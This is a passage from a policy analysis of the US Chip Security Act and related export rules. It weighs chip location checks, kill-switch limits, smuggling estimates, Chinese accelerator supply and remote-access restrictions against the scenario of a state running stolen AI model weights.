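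2. Periodic declarations by a company that all its chips are accounted for.
3. Timed signals between the chip and a trusted landmark server.
4. Any other method, or combination of methods, that can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

The amendment's second option, "attestation", is a statement by a company, not a message signed by a chip. The company must be based in the United States, be a subsidiary of a US-based company, or have the Commerce Department's approval as reliable. US companies and their subsidiaries must also show that they keep continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. A large American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia could probably use this option, but a newly founded distributor would probably find it harder.

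Commerce could therefore comply with the Act without requiring any chip to answer a signal. It could also set different rules for different regions and companies, such as timed signals for small cloud companies in Southeast Asia and declarations for Microsoft's data centres in Europe. Applying the strictest checks to the riskiest customers would be sensible. The amendment does not state how often the checks must happen, though a yearly inventory is much weaker than a daily signal.

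Nvidia's tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, might count as the third option, depending on how Nvidia times the signals and what Commerce means by a "secure" mechanism.

#### Reports and records

Cotton's bill required exporters to report promptly if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. The June amendment only allows Commerce to write such a rule. A Reuters report from the week of the December hearing, published in The Standard as *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, describes notification as compulsory, so the final text may require it.

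Commerce's optional rule would be broader than Cotton's in that a company would have to report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after a reasonable time for checking and repairs. A chip that stopped responding could therefore require a report even if nobody knew where it had gone.

The rule would be narrower than S. 1705 in one respect, because it covers only chips diverted to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that Commerce adds. If a Malaysian company secretly gave its chips to a Chinese user inside Malaysia, the rule would not apply because the chips would not have gone to a destination of concern. S. 1705 would have required an exporter who found out to report the transfer.

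The June amendment allows Commerce to keep a record of every exported chip, with its location and current user. Commerce could demand information for this record from companies that design, make, sell, distribute or guard the chips, whereas S. 1705 covered only holders of export authorisations. The record could expose a suspicious change of user that a location check would miss, but its accuracy would depend on companies knowing who their customers really are.

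### What the Act does not require

The June amendment lists actions that it may not be construed to "direct" Commerce to take. Three of them limit the amendment's use against a stolen model.

One is requiring a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch disables a chip, and geofencing stops it from working outside a permitted area. An offline licence would almost certainly be covered too, because it can stop a chip from working.

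This clause says that the Act does not *direct* Commerce to require a kill switch. It does not say that Commerce may not require one, and it does not forbid manufacturers from building one, so it is weaker than the ban people often describe. Another item on the list preserves the department's other enforcement powers. Congress probably wanted to reassure chip companies and their customers, and a court might well read the clause with that purpose in mind, but a determined administration could still test it.

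Commerce also does not have to require location verification that involves physical changes to hardware. The 2025 drafts referred to "hardware-based" verification, which might have excluded a check that uses the secret key already built into a chip. The new wording more clearly allows such a check. But the sealed enclosures and better protected keys that might slow a hostile state would need new hardware, so the Act's location checks will have to rely on whatever protection manufacturers choose to build.

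The list also excludes chips in the United States. A manufacturer might find it easier to install the same firmware on every chip it sells, but the Act would not require the owner of a chip in Texas to let anyone check it.

The amendment no longer names workload checks, but it requires Commerce to examine tampering and any other method the department considers appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips, so Commerce could still study them. It is unclear whether running stolen weights would count as unauthorised use, because the amendment does not define the phrase and otherwise deals with export violations.

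### The dispute over tracking

Chip companies and supporters of the Act disagree partly over whether tracking works. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to CAIS Action Fund, trade associations also argued in a letter that the technology should be "validated at a global deployment scale" before the Act takes effect.

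CAIS Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can validate tracking on a global scale without first deploying it. It also quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop", and argues that software could add location to the temperature and power data that chips already send out. Commerce could avoid much of the problem by starting with high-risk customers, as the June amendment allows.

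Foster has claimed that Nvidia was more confident in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) describes an interview he gave to MIT Technology Review on 12 November. He said Nvidia's representatives responded "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions, but never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster also said he had not asked why the company didn't track its chips voluntarily, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

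Nvidia's own conduct is more convincing than an unconfirmed account from a supporter of the bill. Eighteen days after the interview, the company announced that it would require many foreign cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, and after Huang's Senate testimony it promoted the software as a "new piece of technology". That requirement makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible. However, the industry could still be right that the technology is untested against an owner who is trying to cheat.

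#### Back doors and cybersecurity

Nvidia has publicly objected that controls built into a chip make it less secure. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. In August, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that chips should have neither back doors nor kill switches, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit these features.

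This is a serious argument against a kill switch, because someone who stole its keys could disable chips at hospitals and power companies as well as those held by smugglers. The argument is much weaker against a timed location check, in which the chip accepts no commands. Even so, any software that communicates with the outside world could contain a flaw, and an attacker who took over a landmark server could use it to look for one.

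The June amendment partly addresses the objection. It requires Commerce to consider whether each possible improvement would introduce new vulnerabilities, and to prioritize reducing risks to cybersecurity and confidentiality. The clause on kill switches also covers mechanisms that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. Huizenga's 2025 draft lacked the word "meaningfully", so the newer wording seems to allow small risks.

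Customers may distrust a tracked chip no matter how the tracking works. China questioned Nvidia before any tracking law existed. In Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*, industry executives warn that compulsory tracking would discourage export deals, and trade groups say this would give Chinese competitors more of the world market. The article adds that the three bills could hurt AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, and companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI that are trying to build data centres abroad.

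Supporters also have a commercial argument, which has been in the legislation from the start. S. 1705 stated that better protection against smuggling could allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to partner countries. The June amendment calls for Commerce to recommend such changes for chips that have the mechanisms. It does not guarantee that controls will be relaxed, so a company would have to pay for tracking before it knew whether it would gain any sales.

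#### Whether smuggling is a serious problem

Nvidia has also changed its account of how much smuggling there is. In May 2025, Huang said there was "no evidence" that anyone was smuggling Nvidia's AI chips to China, The Wire China reported in *To Track or Not to Track* (2025). In early October 2026, according to Infobae, the company said the diversion that authorities and journalists had found was insignificant compared with the computing power China already had.

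Two months later, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." The Los Angeles Times article *'I need to be more careful'* (2026) reports that he described "sources of leakages" in a vast supply chain, but did not believe that Megaspeed had diverted chips. His testimony confirmed that smuggling happens, but did not establish how much. Tracking would help measure it, which is a reason to adopt tracking even if some smugglers get around it.

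Senators in both parties focused mainly on chips reaching China. Eastland reports that before the hearing, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, promoted the bills by saying that any exported chip should be tagged "so we can tell what country it goes to". In his opening statement, Scott also objected to Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). The Chip Security Act would do little about such remote use, which Congress is addressing through separate legislation.

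### Running a stolen model under the Act

This scenario involves the 16 H100s that can run one copy of the example model, and assumes that the June amendment is in force and Commerce has finished its rules.

Running the stolen model on chips in an approved data centre in Malaysia breaks none of the Act's requirements. Inspectors counting the chips will find all 16. A cloud company that rents them out can truthfully declare that they are accounted for, and timed signals will show that they are not in China. Restoring the workload study from S. 1705 would not quickly change this, because the available methods cannot identify a model without the operator's help. However, the study could have funded some of the research that might eventually make this possible.

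If a front company sends the chips to Shenzhen, how soon anyone notices depends on which mechanism Commerce chose. With daily signals, the chips would miss a check within a day of being unplugged. With yearly inspections, it might take almost a year for anyone to notice, and the chips could process up to 365 billion tokens in that time, at the rate of a billion a day used earlier. In either case, the chips would keep running after the discovery, because the Act gives nobody a way to switch them off. If the front company still existed, Commerce could penalise it under existing export law and refuse it more chips.

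The Act does not apply to chips in the United States unless they are exported. A foreign intelligence service could use a front company to rent 16 chips from an American cloud company and upload the stolen weights, and it would have no reason to export the chips. The cloud company's checks on its customers might reveal the scheme, and the theft itself would still be a crime.

The Act could be more effective against a state that wants tens of thousands of chips, because Commerce's record could help investigators block later shipments. But the June amendment does not fund the investigations.

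### Foster's plan for 2027

Foster has said that in 2027 he will return to the part of his first proposal that Congress left out. According to Infobae, his new bill would require licences to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. He has not published the bill's text.

The check's effect would depend heavily on how Foster defines it. A check at every startup, as in his 2025 plan, would also stop a chip in an isolated data centre. If the check happened only when the chip connected to the internet, a thief could avoid it by staying offline. Foster would also have to decide whether to cover chips in the United States, where licensing would be most disruptive but the Chip Security Act offers no protection.

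The grounds for refusing a licence matter just as much. His 2025 proposal was about compliance with export controls, so it would not have stopped the 16 chips in Malaysia. Commerce would have to know which chips had been diverted to refuse them licences. The June amendment's record of locations and users could supply that information, which would make the Chip Security Act a useful first step towards licensing even though it requires no licences itself.

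Foster told MIT Technology Review that the Huang affair had increased his colleagues' support for location checks. According to Lau and colleagues, his party will control Congress from January, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Neither fact shows that a licensing bill could pass. The 42 to 0 committee vote was for a tracking bill, and the drafts from before and after that vote both state that they do not require a kill switch.

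President Trump could also veto a licensing bill. Eastland describes him as a close ally of Huang and reports that the White House backed Nvidia's successful 2025 campaign to remove another chip measure from the defence bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if every member voted, Foster would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

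## Older, smuggled, rented and Chinese-made chips

The Chip Security Act would apply to chips exported after its rules take effect. A state that steals a model could instead use chips it already has, smuggles in, makes itself or rents abroad. China has the most options, and even without rented chips it probably has between 400,000 and 1.7 million H100s' worth of computing power that no US mechanism covers.

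### Chips sold lawfully

Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best accelerators until the United States introduced export controls in 2022, and the H800 until October 2023. They later bought the H20, which is weaker but can still run a large model on one eight-chip server. These older chips are hard to count because Nvidia reports revenue, not the number of chips it sells. DeepSeek alone used about 2,200 H800s at its peak in February 2025. The totals below are somewhat low because they leave out these older chips.

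The H200 is easier to estimate. After President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy it, the Commerce Department approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by 11 May 2026. According to Lau and colleagues, none had shipped by then. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending 25 October, then announced in November that it was no longer shipping them.

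$2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips at $30,000 each, or 48,000 at the $50,000 used earlier, which includes servers and networking. This roughly fits a Reuters report, carried in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s.

Reuters also reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, since 600,000 chips at $30,000 each would be worth $18 billion. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sales or the number is too high. If the chips are there, Beijing could let them in once it had a stolen model to run.

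The US licences would not help much after delivery, because none of the conditions listed by Financial Express tracks a chip or limits what it can do. The conditions include customer screening, independent testing in the United States, and a cap on shipments at half the number sold to US customers for domestic use.

### Smuggled chips

The estimate mentioned earlier, of more than 450,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, far exceeds the number anyone has documented. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found in Chinese government records that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China.

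The universities paid about $30,000 per chip. At that price, the 50 shipments contained roughly 440 chips, for a total of about 500. Criminal cases suggest a larger trade. US prosecutors have charged smuggling rings with trying to move more than $160 million of Nvidia processors, according to TRT World. At the same price, that would be about 5,000 chips.

C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the problem because it counted only chips the documents named. Smugglers have good reason to leave those names out. The true number is therefore probably many times higher than 500, but these cases are not enough to confirm an estimate of 450,000.

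Megaspeed, the Singapore company under US investigation, could change the smuggling total considerably. It imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, or roughly 90,000 to 150,000 chips at the two prices above. C4ADS found that its ultimate owners may have ties to China, but did not establish that its chips went there. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the company is suspected of diversion and also sells computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in South-East Asia. Chips in those data centres are rented, not smuggled, so Megaspeed's imports should not all be added to the total. On 23 November, Commerce put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which restricts a company's access to US technology.

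### Chinese-made chips

Chinese accelerators are probably the Chinese government's most dependable source of chips, since no US exporter or regulator has to approve them. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei aims to make about 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips in 2026. Huawei also says it has deployed more than 1,000 "super-nodes" of the earlier Ascend 910C, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). A super-node links many chips into one large machine, up to 384 in Huawei's main 910C version, so 1,000 of them would contain up to 384,000 chips.

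Huawei may miss its target of 750,000 chips. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to make the chips without the most advanced lithography machines, and many come out defective. Full-scale shipments were expected only in the second half of the year.

Huawei's Ascend chips are also individually weaker than Nvidia's best, as the company's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, acknowledges in Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. If we roughly assume that each does half the work of an H100, 750,000 of them would equal 375,000 H100s.

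These chips can already run a model much like the example. DeepSeek's V4 has up to 1 trillion parameters, with about 37 billion active for each token. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's full super-node line supported V4 on the day of its release in April 2026, and that Alibaba and Tencent were offering it within hours. Huawei's engineers had reportedly worked with DeepSeek beforehand. A thief would need skilled engineers and some time to adapt a stolen American model without its developer's help, but judging by V4, the chips themselves would probably not prevent it.

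Chinese chip production will probably grow. SMIC wants to increase its most advanced capacity fivefold over two years, and Huawei is adding two factories. Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, is due in early 2027 with twice the performance of its predecessor.

### The total

The table converts these estimates into H100 equivalents. It counts each Ascend chip as half an H100 and each smuggled Nvidia chip as one.

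| Route | Method | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200s delivered under licence | revenue divided by price | 48,000 | 80,000 |
| H200s in Hong Kong | reported stock, if Beijing admits them | 0 | 600,000 |
| Smuggled chips, 2024 and 2025 | documented cases, or the published estimate | 500 | 450,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 1,000 super-nodes of 384 chips | 190,000 | 190,000 |
| Ascend 950PR, 2026 | half of Huawei's target, or all of it | 190,000 | 375,000 |
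| Total | | about 430,000 | about 1.7 million |

Taking the high figure for every route except Hong Kong gives a total of about 1.1 million. China's use of AI suggests this is the right order of magnitude. City News Service puts the country's inference at around 500 trillion tokens a day, which would take about 1.2 million H800s at the efficiency DeepSeek reported in 2025. The comparison is rough because some Chinese companies run models abroad and many use smaller ones.

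### Why updates won't reach most of these chips

In principle, Nvidia could use firmware or software updates to control some older chips, provided the hardware can prove its identity. According to TRT World, Nvidia was exploring support for Hopper and for Ampere, the generation that includes the A100, before it released Fleet Intelligence. The finished product attests only newer chips. Hopper's exclusion is a limit of the service rather than the hardware, since the H100 can already attest itself for confidential computing. Ampere would be harder to cover because it is not on Nvidia's list of chips with that feature.

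An update also works only if the owner installs it, which a smuggler has little reason to do. Nvidia could withhold future software from anyone who refused, but the stolen model would still run on the software the owner already had. Nvidia can't update Huawei's chips, which make up about half of the 1.1 million.

Retrofitting is therefore more useful for chips still in lawful hands outside China, because it could make them harder to use if someone diverted them later. It could slow the growth of the uncovered stock but would do very little to shrink it.

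### How long the stock would last

Uncovered chips eventually break or become too expensive to keep running. If a fixed share retires each year and new chips arrive at the end of each year, the number left is:

chips after t years = S × (1 − r)ᵗ + A × [1 − (1 − r)ᵗ] ÷ r

S is the number at the start, r is the share that retires each year, and A is the number added each year. The table shows the stock after five years with r at 15 per cent. The first two rows use round numbers for illustration, and the rest use the estimates above, in H100 equivalents.

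| Case | At the start | Added each year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new chips | 1,000,000 | 0 | 444,000 |
| Some new chips | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 815,000 |
| Low estimate, Huawei at half its 2026 target | 430,000 | 190,000 | about 900,000 |
| Middle estimate, Huawei at its 2026 target | 1,100,000 | 375,000 | about 1.9 million |
| The same, with smuggling at its estimated rate | 1,100,000 | 600,000 | about 2.7 million |

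The 444,000 chips left in the first case could run more than 27,000 copies of the example model, about 180 services with DeepSeek's traffic, or 16 million agents. With no new chips, a stock of 1 million would take 22 years to fall below the 27,000 chips needed for a million agents, and 37 years to fall below the 2,500 needed for a national service.

These results depend on the retirement rate, which is only a guess. If 30 per cent of the chips retired each year, 168,000 would remain after five years, still enough for 6 million agents. If only 5 per cent retired each year, 774,000 would remain. The lower rate may be more realistic for a state that needs the chips, because a chip that a cloud company retires as unprofitable can often still run a model.

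New supply matters even more. In both cases based on the middle estimate, the stock grows despite retirements. Stopping all smuggling would leave about 830,000 fewer chips after five years, which is a good reason to track exports, but the remaining 1.9 million would be enough for any of the uses discussed here.

### Slower chips and competing needs

These totals may overstate the danger, because older chips are slower and a thief could not use every chip in the country for a stolen model.

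An A100 does about a third as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100, so running a million agents might take about 85,000 A100s instead of 27,000 H100s. The A100s would also use more electricity. If each H100 draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 27,000 of them would use about $26 million of electricity a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Older chips that needed three times as much electricity would raise the bill to about $80 million. A company competing on price would care about the difference, but a government that wanted a million agents for weapons research could easily pay it.

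Competition for chips is a more serious limit. Huawei has admitted that it can't make enough chips to meet demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*), and the price of the 950PR has reportedly risen by about 20 per cent. Most of these chips belong to companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which would not want to give them up.

How much this matters depends on what the state wants to do. China's present inference might need 1.2 million chips. Running a single copy of a model would take a negligible share of that number, a national service with DeepSeek's traffic 0.2 per cent, a million agents 2.3 per cent, and ten million agents 23 per cent.

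A national service might not need extra chips. If the stolen model were better than the Chinese models already in use, companies could switch to it and run it on the same chips. The state would then give up some secrecy but very little computing power.

Competing demand for chips would therefore not stop a Chinese government from running one copy, a national service or even a million agents. It would start to matter at several million agents, when the state would have to take a noticeable share of chips from other work. At tens of millions, the chip shortage would probably be the main limit, and keeping more chips out of China would directly reduce what the government could do.

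Larger models would lower these limits. Huawei, which profits from such expectations, forecasts that models will exceed 100 trillion parameters by 2030, according to City News Service. One copy of a stolen model that large, stored at one byte per parameter, would need at least 1,250 H100s just to hold the weights.

Other states have far fewer chips. Xu says Huawei has no plans for large-scale exports because demand at home is too high, although some countries with urgent needs may get limited numbers. Iran or North Korea could probably get 16 chips, but might struggle to get the 2,500 needed for a national service. Renting would be an obvious alternative.

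### Renting chips in another country

A rented chip stays in the country its export licence allows, while the user sends it work over the internet from another country. Chinese companies have rented chips this way for years. In January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel told ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, was a top cloud customer of Oracle and Google. Patel also said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

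Running a stolen model on rented chips is riskier for the thief than running it on their own, because the weights have to go onto someone else's computer. Confidential computing, which hides a developer's weights from the cloud company, would reduce that risk because it could also hide stolen weights.

On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department released a rule on this kind of remote access. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or one of 22 arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. TPP is a chip's peak rate of computation multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates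 that 758 H100s or 334 B200s would exceed the limit.

The rule covers inference as well as training because it counts the computing power a customer can use, whatever they use it for. Eastland describes it as a first step towards blocking access to clusters that could train advanced models, but 758 H100s is a low threshold for that purpose. The one notable exception, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), is for systems that only rank or recommend things such as products and videos, so a service that generates text doesn't qualify.

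One copy of the example model on 16 H100s would use 2 per cent of the limit. A customer could rent up to 757 H100s without triggering it, enough to run 47 copies or about 28,000 agents. The national service would need three times the limit, and a million agents would need 36 times the limit.

A state might try to split a larger operation among several data centres. The rule adds together sites that share work or resources "as a unified whole", even if only a digital connection links them. A public chatbot that sends each user to the least busy site would therefore probably count as one operation. Separate groups of agents, each rented through its own front company, would be harder to connect. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule also covers intermediaries that train or provide models for companies in the restricted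 countries.

Enforcement depends on knowing who the customers are. Suppliers must obtain information about a data centre's customer checks, including checks on who owns or controls each customer. If the data centre refuses, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a violation unless the supplier can resolve the concern. These rules will probably stop customers who are open about being Chinese. They will be less reliable against an intelligence service using a company in a third country, since investigators are still trying to establish who is behind Megaspeed after years of multi-billion-dollar imports.

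One advantage of the rule over new hardware is that it can apply to chips already installed abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre that starts providing restricted access needs permission even if it received its chips earlier. Data centres that already provide such access have 90 days from the rule's effective date to get a licence.

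It is much stricter than a condition Nvidia set earlier in November. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* reports that Nvidia told data-centre operators to get at least 51 per cent of their business from non-Chinese companies. If business is proportional to chips, an operator with 60,000 H100s could still have rented more than 29,000 to Chinese customers, enough to run a million agents.

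The rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale notes that Commerce used to advise that providing computing power was not subject to its export regulations. The department also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which has passed the House but not become law. Even if the rule survives, it does not cover data centres in the United States, and neither does the Chip Security Act. The rule also formally removed an earlier export control on model weights, though that control's licence requirement would have done little to prevent theft.

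Congress may go further with the AI Overwatch Act, which congressional leaders have agreed to put in the annual defence bill alongside the Chip Security Act. According to a July summary from Senator Jim Banks (2026), who leads the Overwatch Act, it would ban exports of the most advanced chips to countries of concern for 18 months. Before licensing less advanced chips, Commerce would also have to certify that the exports would not facilitate unauthorised remote access.

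Later accounts describe broader limits on remote access. Eastland writes that the bill is meant to stop Chinese AI firms from remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centres. Lau and colleagues describe an updated version that would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. A ban on access would presumably cover inference too, but that depends on the final text, including whether it sets a minimum amount of computing power. With no minimum, renting 16 of the banned chips to run a stolen model would be illegal but still very hard to notice.
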